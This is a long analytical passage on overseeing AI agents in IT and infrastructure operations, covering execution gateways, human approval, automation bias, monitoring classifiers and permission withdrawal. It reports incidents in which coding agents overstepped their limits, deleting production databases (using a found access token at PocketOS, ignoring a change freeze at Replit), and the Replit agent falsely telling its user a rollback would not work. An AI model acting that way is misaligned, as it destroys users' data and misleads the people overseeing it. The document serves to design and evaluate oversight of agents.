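Companies outside Google follow similar steps. LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026), by an engineer who builds diagnostic agents, recommends at least 30 days of shadow running, then read-only help, then automatic repair of a few defined problems. The team that owns a system must agree to each type of action. Most organisations the engineer has worked with are still in the first two phases. Thirty days is a weak criterion on its own, because a small company might have only five database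 incidents in that time.

### The case for stopping at read-only access

Companies can gain a good deal from an agent at L1. In Google's controlled comparison, machine-written hypotheses cut the time to mitigation by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also report a cut of roughly 44% from Investigation Dashboards, which gather the anomalies, recent changes and past incidents relevant to an alert on one page. The 44% is less reliable because their paper describes no controlled comparison for it, and it covers only "supported incidents", which may be easier to diagnose. Engineers can also start repairs directly from the dashboard, so some of the time saved may come from faster execution.

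Jonathan Lebert, who leads work on AI for IT operations at the consultancy Booz Allen, told TechTarget that companies today gain most from help with decisions and don't need full autonomy to benefit. *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents* (Meesala, 2026) goes further and recommends that agents draft repairs but not carry them out, with human approval as a permanent part of the design. Meesala recommends this after building an agent that was confidently wrong in a simulated system.

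Read-only agents can still do harm through the people who follow their advice. In March 2026 Amazon acknowledged that one outage in its online store involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. The tool had inferred the advice from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames the outage on a user error that its systems failed to contain, not on AI.

Google wants to go beyond L1 because it expects AI to increase the amount of new code as much as fourfold and wants to keep the cost of operations steady. However, it publishes no measurement of how much time AI Operator saves by making repairs without approval.

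The main benefit of L3 over L2 is that the agent doesn't have to wait for approval. Suppose an outage costs the shop $200 a minute and an engineer takes ten minutes to respond. Acting without approval saves $2,000. If a wrong database repair costs $50,000, L3 breaks even with L2 when the engineer would have stopped one repair in 25 because it was wrong. If the engineer is already at the screen and approves within a minute, L3 saves only $200 and breaks even at one in 250. L3 is therefore easier to justify at night than during working hours.

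### One repair through an execution gateway

An *execution gateway* is conventional software that checks every action an agent proposes and alone can carry it out. Google's gateway is Actus. If the shop had a gateway like it, the proposal to restore write mode on the order database would go through these steps:

1. The agent identifies itself with its own account and not an engineer's, so that the records show who acted. It has no standing access to the database and receives permission only for this action.
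2. It selects "restore write mode" from a list of available actions and names the order database. The gateway fills in the remaining details and produces an exact plan.
3. The gateway does a *dry run*, a simulated execution that reports what would change. Here, the database would go from read-only to accepting writes, and nothing else would change.
4. The gateway confirms that the action addresses an open incident.
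5. It checks whether anyone else, human or agent, is changing the same database.
6. It calculates a risk score from current conditions, such as other incidents, releases in progress and the time of day.
7. If the score is high or the system is in an unusual state, the gateway downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
8. It carries out the command and keeps checking whether the repair has worked.

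Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once, but it can't undo a completed change.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how Google calculates the risk score or report how often the gateway downgrades a request. If an engineer approves the repair eight minutes after the dry run, someone else may have changed the database in the meantime, so an operator who builds a gateway should make it repeat its checks immediately before execution.

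The list of available actions matters as much as the checks. Meesala warns against giving an agent a tool that can run any command, because safety then depends on the model choosing correctly every time. Google requires that no tool be able to take down production by itself, whoever calls it. For example, software that handles requests to move traffic away from a site first confirms that the other sites have enough capacity.

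*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) similarly separates proposing, admitting and executing a change. The agent submits its proposal as a structured contract with a digest of the supporting evidence. A broker executes the change only if the proposal has a certificate. If the digest is a standard cryptographic digest, an auditor can later check whether anyone has altered the evidence.

### Variable reasoning and fixed execution

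A gateway is meant to let an agent's reasoning vary, but not the execution of its proposals. It would apply the same checks to the matching proposals from runs 1 to 4 in the shop and, under the same conditions, treat them identically. Lebert recommends this division of labour, in which the agent reasons and deterministic systems validate and execute its proposals.

Control engineers have used a related idea, *runtime assurance*, for machines whose main controller is too complex to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its best-known form, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller continuously calculates a safe response. If a monitor detects imminent danger, a switch transfers control to the simple controller. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777. Its complex controller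 performs well in many conditions, and a second controller, based on the older and simpler 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Engineers call the states where this is possible the *recovery region*. Suppose a water tank overflows at 100 cm, the water can rise by 0.5 cm per second, and the simple controller needs ten seconds to close the inlet valve. The water could rise 5 cm while the valve closes, so the recovery region ends at 95 cm. If the monitor checks once a second, it has to switch at 94.5 cm, because the water could pass 95 cm before the next check.

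An unverified controller can therefore run the pump without endangering the tank. But the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the switching logic work correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. A gateway has the same weakness. If its list of open incidents is out of date, it could permit an agent to repair something an engineer has already fixed.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification before deployment always leave a gap, because nobody can anticipate everything a system will encounter. This argument applies equally to agents in IT, but the tank's guarantee does not. Engineers can calculate how fast water rises, but they have no comparable formula for what happens to a shop when its database starts accepting writes. They also have no simple controller that can end any outage.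 The gateway falls back to doing nothing and calling an engineer, and customers still can't pay while they wait. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests language models' advice to industrial plants, also separates proposals from an independent check and acknowledges that it doesn't provide the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

The problem is harder with several agents. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that when controllers operate independently, engineers have to consider how the controllers interact, as well as each decision. Suppose the shop runs at two sites, and one agent moves traffic from the first to the second while another does the reverse. Each change might be safe alone, but together they could leave the shop without a working site. A check for concurrent changes can prevent this only if both agents use the same gateway.

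### A permitted action that is wrong for the situation

Suppose an engineer is moving the order database's data to another machine and has made the database read-only with a command that did not go through the gateway. Payments fail, and the agent proposes restoring write mode. It has a valid account, and the action is on the list. The dry run correctly predicts the change, the incident is open, no other change is on record, and it is a quiet hour, so the risk score is low.

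The gateway carries out the command, customers can pay again and the alert clears, so the repair passes the checks after execution. But new orders are now going to the old machine. If the engineer has already copied the data, those orders will be missing when the shop switches to the new machine.

Meesala's own validation rule has the same limitation. It lets an agent set the size of a database connection pool (the number of connections a program keeps open to its database) only between 5 and 100. The rule rejects a proposal of 500 but accepts one of 6, even if the service needs 60 connections and would stop working with 6.

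The operator can make some of this context available to the gateway. An engineer who freezes a database could set a lock that the gateway must respect. The gateway could also refuse to restore write mode until the agent has read the maintenance schedule, much as SafeActBench requires certain facts before an action. These rules help only in situations somebody has foreseen, and a lock works only if the engineer remembers to set it.

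*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes that several reviewers check whether a change makes sense before it reaches the gateway. The gateway can enforce the review procedure with certainty, but the reviewers' judgement remains probabilistic. If the reviewers are language models that see the same evidence as the agent, they may make the same mistakes.

An operator can use shadow running to estimate what share of the agent's mistakes a gateway would stop. The operator collects the wrong repairs the agent proposed and puts them through the gateway's checks without executing them. If the agent is wrong in 1% of incidents and the gateway blocks 12 of 20 wrong repairs, about 0.4% of incidents would still end in a wrong change. Twenty examples give only a rough estimate, but it is better than assuming the gateway stops every mistake.

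### When a change can't be undone

A wrong change that passes every check does less damage if engineers can reverse it. An action is *reversible* if engineers can return the system to an acceptable state in an acceptable time and without lasting loss. Reversing the command doesn't always achieve this. In the frozen database example, a single command would make the database read-only again but wouldn't move the new orders to the other machine. Deleting a temporary file is reversible in practice if the program creates it again.

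Rollback gets harder as more changes follow the one that caused the problem. Suppose release 41 of the order service contains a fault and release 50 is live when the agent finds it. Returning to release 40 would also remove the nine later releases, one of which may have fixed a security hole. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a *pull request* is a proposed code change) and expect it to grow as AI speeds up development.

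One proposal is to use settings that switch off a single feature without touching the rest of the program. Another is to have AI quickly write and release a targeted patch, which would leave later releases in place. Switching off a feature is easier to test in advance, because a patch that a model writes during an outage is a new change that needs its own checks.

Backups can fail too. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and all its volume-level backups in one call. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to press a stop button. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports Crane's account and a 30-hour outage.

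The cloud provider, Railway, disputes part of this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and it recovered the customer's data. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the customer's entire account, and the agent used it to delete the database while working on an unrelated problem. Railway's software carried out the request because it was valid.

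Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay there. An operator's gateway would have the same gap if the agent could find a password or token that bypassed it. The operator therefore has to build the approved route to production and remove the others.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another case, in which a failed backup left a Swedish television production unable to recover a finished season. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blame an AI agent, while the broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor". A working backup would have prevented the loss either way. Engineers should test a backup by restoring it before they grant a permission that relies on it.

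### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit and had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. It also told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

The freeze failed because it was an instruction to the agent and did not limit its access. SaaStr says the agent could reach the production database directly during development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. He also said the agent had lacked the right internal documents, according to TechTarget.

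The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but its own explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. According to The Stack, the affair was overblown and Lemkin accepted the agent's claim about rollback too easily. Masad said that customers could restore a whole project with one click. That would have limited the damage, but it doesn't explain why an agent working in development could delete production data.

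The facts of the Amazon case are less certain. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let their coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. According to its unnamed sources, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours in December 2025. Reuters relayed the report, which also mentioned a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

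In a published rebuttal, Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and called the claim of a second event entirely false. Amazon told CRN that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, 2026). It has since required peer review for production access.

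The two accounts of the December interruption are partly compatible. A role with too many permissions explains how someone or something could delete the environment, but not why Kiro would choose to, if the Financial Times' sources are right that it did. Amazon's remedy is sensible under either account, because tighter access would have limited a careless engineer as well as an agent.

The cases at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon show that an agent's access can extend far beyond its task without anyone noticing until something breaks. The agents were coding tools, not incident responders, and the cases don't show how often agents cause damage, since journalists rarely report successful changes.

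### Whether fixed rules can keep pace

Some analysts doubt that fixed rules can keep up with infrastructure that grows and changes quickly. TechTarget reports the concern that rules and runbooks will limit agents to the simple, specific operations that earlier automation could handle. Roy Illsley of Omdia expects companies to eventually remove people from the process because they slow it down. If rules can't keep up either, another model might have to check the agent.

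Atindriyo Sanyal, co-founder of Galileo, says using language models as judges doesn't scale to millions of transactions. Cisco, which bought Galileo in April 2026, now promotes smaller, cheaper models for this work. Sanyal has a product to sell, and analysts disagree about whether such models will be reliable or save money.

Lebert defends fixed limits, arguing that every action an agent takes should be bounded, observable, testable, reversible and governed, so that small model errors don't become major failures.

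Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "rule" for both runbooks and limits on actions. Runbooks have to cover every kind of fault, so if the shop can suffer 300 kinds, it needs up to 300 runbooks, and each new service adds more. A gateway only needs limits for each type of action, and the shop's agent might take only three types. For example, the rule that the agent may move traffic away from a site only if the other sites have spare capacity applies whatever caused the fault. Frey's complaint that people had to update older tools by hand is therefore a stronger argument against runbooks than against gateways.

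Limits on actions still go out of date. If the shop grows until it needs 150 database connections, a maximum of 100 will block the right repair, and customers will wait for an engineer. A limit that has become too generous is more dangerous. If the shop classed a payment service as minor when it was an experiment, the agent can still restart it without approval even if it now handles half of all sales.

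Google's practice suggests that fixed checks can work in a very large system, as long as the model can choose how to investigate. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how much work it takes to maintain the checks or how often they block a correct repair. An operator can estimate how often that happens by recording each blocked proposal that an engineer then carries out anyway. Engineers also have to review the agent's permissions whenever a service becomes more important, to find limits that are too loose.

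## Human approval and monitoring once the agent can act

At autonomy level L2, an engineer approves each repair before software carries it out. Suppose the agent is wrong in 2% of its proposals and the engineer catches half of the wrong ones. One action in 100 is then still wrong:

0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.01

Over 10,000 proposals a year, the engineer stops 100 wrong changes and lets another 100 through. For rollbacks, where the online shop's operator could tolerate at most one mistake in 400, the engineer would have to catch 87.5% of the wrong proposals. Engineers also reject good proposals. If this engineer rejected 5% of the correct ones, 490 useful repairs a year would be delayed.

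The approver may also catch the same mistakes as the execution gateway. Suppose the gateway blocks 60% of wrong proposals. If the approver catches half of the rest, 20% of wrong proposals get past both. But if the approver only notices mistakes that the gateway also blocks, 40% get through and the approval step prevents no additional errors. This supports the recommendation in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) to measure how often a person and an AI system fail together, as well as how accurate the AI is.

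### When approval is an independent check

An agent may ask to restore write mode on an order database that an engineer deliberately made read-only for a migration. Everything in the request can be true, so an approver who reads nothing else will probably agree. An approver who also checks the maintenance schedule will find the migration and refuse.

To refuse a request, the approver needs a few minutes, access to information that the agent did not select, and enough experience to know that a database may be read-only on purpose. Requests must also be few enough that the approver can realistically open the schedule every time. An operator can't assume that these conditions hold. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need their own tests.

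Most organisations depend heavily on human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead an engineer to approve a wrong repair because the agent proposed it (an error of commission) or to overlook a second fault because the agent didn't report it (an error of omission).

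In the largest recent test with an agent, people rejected few dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that decides whether to block a command, stopped 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

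Anthropic sells the agent and used the result to justify replacing most manual approvals with the classifier. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and an engineer responsible for the shop's database would presumably be more careful.

But an engineer would also see fewer mistakes, and people are worse at spotting rare ones. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images. Taking the majority answer of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to make the same mistake. Approving repairs is a different task, but an agent that is wrong 2% of the time gives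 its approvers even fewer mistakes to find. A second approver could still help if either one can block a repair, but together they would also reject more good repairs.

Experts make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

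In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' results because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. The pathologists had also made their own estimates before seeing the advice, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this makes people rely less on wrong advice. Time pressure did not make the pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

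Automation bias may also be weaker in real work than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Those four studies all used experts doing tasks from their own work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the field because most controlled studies use artificial tasks.

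None of these experiments had engineers approving repairs to a live system, so it is an assumption that an approver catches half of the wrong proposals. The operator has to measure how many its own approvers catch.

### What the approver sees, and how often

The design of an approval request affects how many mistakes people catch. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's office tasks. Each used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had copied raw invoice data into the file it was about to send. The recipient was approved and the file name looked normal, so the request gave no sign of the problem.

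| The approver sees | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last display shows the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, with links to the supporting events. Software builds it from its own record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's account of them. The adjusted difference between the last two rows is 7.9 points, but the interval includes zero, so the displays may not differ. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both displays led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

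A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. In the team's earlier tests, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

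The shop's gateway could include the result of its dry run and that database's entries in the maintenance schedule in the approval request. Many current tools show less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and linked 31 of them to requests that showed a command but not its effect. In about 80 others, the user had switched off approvals, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

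People do object when a request seems worth reading. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users may often reject plans over taste rather than safety, but an operator could still ask engineers to approve one complete repair plan and let the gateway check each command.

Extra work can also make people less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes, as it did in an experiment with 2,784 people cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. may approve a faulty repair because approving it takes one click and rejecting it means starting an investigation.

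Cutting the number of approval requests can speed up the response but leave more attacks uncontained. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated a security team handling 73 attack cases. With a human reviewing every alert, the team contained 32 attacks, in a median time of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. When a language model could dismiss alerts and isolate suspicious machines or users on its own, the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day. But the team contained only 17 attacks, and two of the 16 automatic actions each day affected an innocent person, such as an engineer working on an incident. The paper concludes that automation suits a narrow set of high-confidence actions that can do little damage.

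An operator can test its approvers by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal that the gateway will never execute, and telling them afterwards whether they caught it. This may also make them better at the job. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues gave people feedback on practice images mixed in with their normal work. Only 20% of the normal images showed cancerous cells, and people missed fewer of these when half of the practice images were cancerous. The operator should run these tests on closed incidents or during drills, because a fake proposal during a real outage would waste time.

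### Whether engineers lose the skill to intervene

The engineer also needs to stay skilled enough to disagree with the agent. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need for it. Suppose 20 engineers at the shop share 1,600 rollbacks a year, or 80 each. If an agent takes over 95% of them, each engineer does four a year, and those four are probably the ones the agent couldn't handle.

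Some evidence of this loss comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that endoscopists' detection rate without AI help fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* says there is little evidence on whether such tools improve or weaken skills.

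Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google take a different view, writing that as AI takes over low-level repairs, trying to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They want engineers to set limits on agents, govern their behaviour and curate golden data.

This is convincing for routine work. Engineers don't need to restart 8,000 web servers a year by hand to stay in practice, and doing so would leave them less time to improve the checks. It is less convincing for difficult incidents, and Google's design depends on people who can handle them. AI Operator hands engineers the cases it can't diagnose, experts have to verify the gold labels, and the emergency stop leaves engineers in charge during a serious outage. The paper offers no evidence that people who only supervise agents can still do this work.

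An operator can keep the skills it needs without doing all the work manually. Engineers can diagnose saved incidents from the agent's test set without the agent's help, and the operator can track their speed and accuracy. The operator would then notice a decline in skill before an outage exposed it.

### Signals from live use

Monitoring can stop a wrong repair only if the signal arrives before the agent acts.

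| Signal | When it arrives | A harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The run departs from a reference trajectory | Before the action | The agent found another valid route |
| The agent repeats calls or gets stuck in a loop | Before the action, or between repair attempts | It is waiting for a slow system |
| The cost of the run rises | Before the action | The incident is hard |
| Parallel runs disagree | Before the action | The repairs have the same effect |
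| Engineers override more proposals | Before that action at L2, but a trend takes weeks to appear | Company policy has changed |
| The fault returns after the repair | Only after the action | A separate fault caused the same alert |

A reference trajectory is the saved record of a successful run on a similar incident. Yagubyan recommends comparing a run's first one or two tool calls with a reference trajectory, because 60% of first divergences fell in the first two steps. This check would happen early and use few resources, but the office tasks behind the 60% figure were very short, and a divergence is not necessarily a mistake, as runs 1 and 2 in the shop show. An early divergence could justify a closer look at the run, but stopping the agent every time would delay many good repairs.

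Repetition is a better reason to intervene, since Riddell and colleagues found that repeating steps without progress was among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis. Checking a database's status five times is normal if the agent is waiting for it to start, so the monitor should count identical calls that return identical results when nothing is pending. For repairs, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require rate limits and *circuit breakers*, automatic cut-offs that stop an agent caught in a loop or using excessive resources.

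Costs often rise when an agent is stuck in a loop, but they can also rise when it is making progress. For example, GLM-5.1 made far more tool calls in Codex than in a simple agent program and diagnosed more faults correctly. The operator could use past successful runs to set a cost limit for each kind of incident, and hand the case to an engineer when the agent exceeds it.

Measuring disagreement between parallel runs costs more because the agent has to run several times on each incident. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28 per run in Incident-Arena, so five runs would cost about $16 per incident. That is little compared with a wrong database repair that costs $50,000, but it is hard to justify for restarting a web server.

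The override rate can stay the same while more wrong actions get through. Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and approvers catch half of its mistakes, so they override 1% of proposals. Later the agent's error rate doubles to 4%, while tired approvers catch only a quarter of its mistakes. They still override 1%, but the wrong actions they approve have risen from 1% to 3% of proposals. The planted proposals would reveal this, because they test the approvers separately from the agent. At L3, nobody approves the repairs, so there is no override rate.

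A returning fault is the most direct evidence of a bad repair, but it comes late. If a program is slowly running out of memory, a restart can clear the alert for hours. The operator should count how often the same alert returns within a day and within a week of the agent's repairs, and compare that with the rate after engineers' repairs. This comparison still misses the frozen database, because restoring write mode ends the alert for good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests measuring *detection delay*, which here would be the time between a wrong change and its discovery.

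### The cost of judging every run

An LLM judge can look for problems that simple counts miss, but running it on every trajectory costs money. If each judgement costs ten cents, judging 10,000 incidents a year costs $1,000. Judging ten million runs a year, which is closer to the scale Sanyal had in mind when he said that LLM judges don't scale, costs $1 million. Many companies could therefore afford to judge every run of an incident agent, but not every run of every agent they own. Judging also takes time, which matters if the agent has to wait for the result before acting.

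Reviewing false alarms can cost more than running the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 runs a year and an engineer spends 15 minutes on each false alarm, the reviews take 125 hours.

Operators can save money by reserving careful judgement for suspicious actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. If a quick answer cost one cent and a reasoned one ten, the classifier would average just under two cents per action.

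The saving came with more missed dangers. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

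This classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic excluded the agent's own text so that it couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and excluded tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. A classifier built this way could detect that an agent was about to delete a database, but it couldn't verify that a status check had returned "read-only". An operator would need a separate check on the evidence behind a diagnosis.

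Smaller specialised models could be cheaper still. Cisco is building its monitoring around Galileo's small model Luna, and TechTarget reports that Datadog has introduced a similar design. Sanyal says companies need the same accuracy at a much lower price, but the article gives no measurements to settle the analysts' doubts. The comparison program that Gill and colleagues trained lost its advantage on a new kind of task, so small models may also do badly on unfamiliar faults.

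A small, specialised model may work for common faults but need retraining as the faults change. The operator can check it by sending a random sample of runs, including runs it passed, to a larger judge model and to engineers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its testers' poor results. That advice is consistent with those results if the operator requires approval only for a few important decisions and gives engineers the time and information to make them.

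### Withdrawing and renewing permission

An agent should keep its permission to act only while the evidence supports it. The operator can decide in advance which events would end that permission and what would restore it.

| Event | What the operator withdraws | Evidence needed to restore it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version or prompt | All unapproved actions by the new version | Saved incidents run on both versions, then shadow running |
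| Changed tool | Actions that depend on the tool | Replay with the new tool's output, and a live test if the tool makes changes |
| New kind of fault | Unapproved repairs of that fault | Staged faults of that kind |
| Drop in measured precision | The affected type of action | A known cause, and enough clean trials after the fix |

The old version of a model can keep its permission to act while the new one runs in shadow mode, unless the provider has retired the old version. Some changes come without notice, so the operator should also rerun a small, fixed set of saved incidents every day. A sudden change in the results would be a reason to return to L2 while engineers look for the cause.

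New kinds of fault are harder to detect because the agent may mistake one for a familiar fault, and then its diagnosis can't be used to trigger human approval. The gateway can use facts that don't depend on the agent. For example, it can require approval whenever the affected service or database system never appeared in a test incident.

A drop in precision takes time to confirm. Suppose experts check 50 randomly chosen repairs a month. If 2% of the agent's repairs are wrong, they will find four or more errors in about 2% of months, so four is a reasonable alarm level. The alarm would go off in 75% of months if the error rate rose to 10%, but in only 24% if it rose to 5%. With 200 checks a month and an alarm level of nine, a rise to 5% would set off the alarm in about two-thirds of months. A single severe mistake should suspend the permission at once, whatever the average error rate.

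Software can sometimes automatically withdraw an agent's permission to act without approval. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks by the gateway could likewise return an infrastructure agent to manual approval until an engineer has reviewed the run.

Withdrawing permission gives the work back to people. The shop's 8,000 restarts a year average about 22 a day, but far more are needed during a large outage, when the agent is also most likely to meet an unfamiliar fault. Returning to L2 is easier than stopping the agent, because at L2 engineers only have to approve the restarts. To find out whether the engineers would cope, the operator can withdraw permission for a day while everything is working.

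## Power, water, nuclear and telecoms: when the action is physical

An operator can withdraw an agent's permission at once, but that doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. In the online shop, engineers can usually fix the system afterwards. In a power grid or a water plant, a command can change equipment within a fraction of a second, and sending another may not undo the change.

### Restoring a database and opening a breaker

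If an agent wrongly restores write mode on the shop's order database, new orders may go to the wrong machine and engineers may spend a day copying them across. An agent at a power company could wrongly open a circuit breaker, the large switch that connects a power line to the grid or cuts it off. If the breaker is on a busy transmission line, the electricity shifts to other lines almost instantly. Lines that carry too much current heat up and sag, and automatic protection disconnects them, which pushes still more current onto the remaining lines.

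If opening a breaker sets off a wider outage, closing it again doesn't undo the outage. Other lines are already off, and power stations that have shut down may need hours to restart. If the grid has split in two, the halves may be out of step, and connecting them could damage generators. Closing a breaker can also be more dangerous than opening one, because a repair crew may be working on the line.

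Some physical actions also have to happen faster than a language model can generate text. A protective relay, which detects a short circuit and signals the breaker to open, typically has about a tenth of a second to clear the fault. At the speeds Zhao and colleagues measured, a model could generate about five tokens in that time, or only one in a deterministic mode.

Relays and reactor shutdown systems perform *safety functions*, automatic responses that bring equipment to a safe state. Engineers must be able to specify when a safety function will act and confirm that it does so every time. Even a deterministic language model wouldn't meet this requirement, because nobody can work out from the model how it would respond to an untested pressure or temperature. Testing alone can't provide this assurance either, because demonstrating even the lowest reliability band in IEC 61508 for frequently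 used functions would take 300,000 failure-free hours.

Serious failures are also rare, so there are few to test an agent on. Suppose a utility has records of 12 major disturbances and an agent diagnoses all of them correctly. With 95% confidence, the utility can claim only that the agent's error rate on such events is below 22%. A simulator can supply thousands more disturbances, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the simulator matches the grid.

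Some physical actions are fairly harmless. For example, raising a cooling setpoint by half a degree within a fixed range is easier to reverse than deleting a database. In telecoms networks, most actions change software settings, which engineers can restore, but a wrong routing change can cut the connection they need to do so. Somebody then has to drive to the site, and people nearby may be unable to call an ambulance in the meantime.

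### Official advice and its status

The most direct official advice on this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

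Safety here means physical safety, so the advice clearly rules out replacing a protective relay with a language model. It is less clear whether the advice rules out an agent that switches lines to restore power after a storm, because that is ordinary operation but becomes a matter of physical safety if a crew is working on one of the lines.

The agencies observe that companies typically use language models in their business networks, on data exported from the plant, and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. They recommend that the plant push data out to an AI system instead of giving the system a lasting connection into the plant. An agent with no route back into the plant can't operate a breaker.

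In May 2026, six of the nine agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers IT environments and refers readers to the December document for governing AI in operational technology. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. They also warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, which makes assurance harder. Yet they note that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, so some organisations are presumably already going further than the advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the low-risk recommendation in August, after an incident in which an agent behaved unexpectedly.

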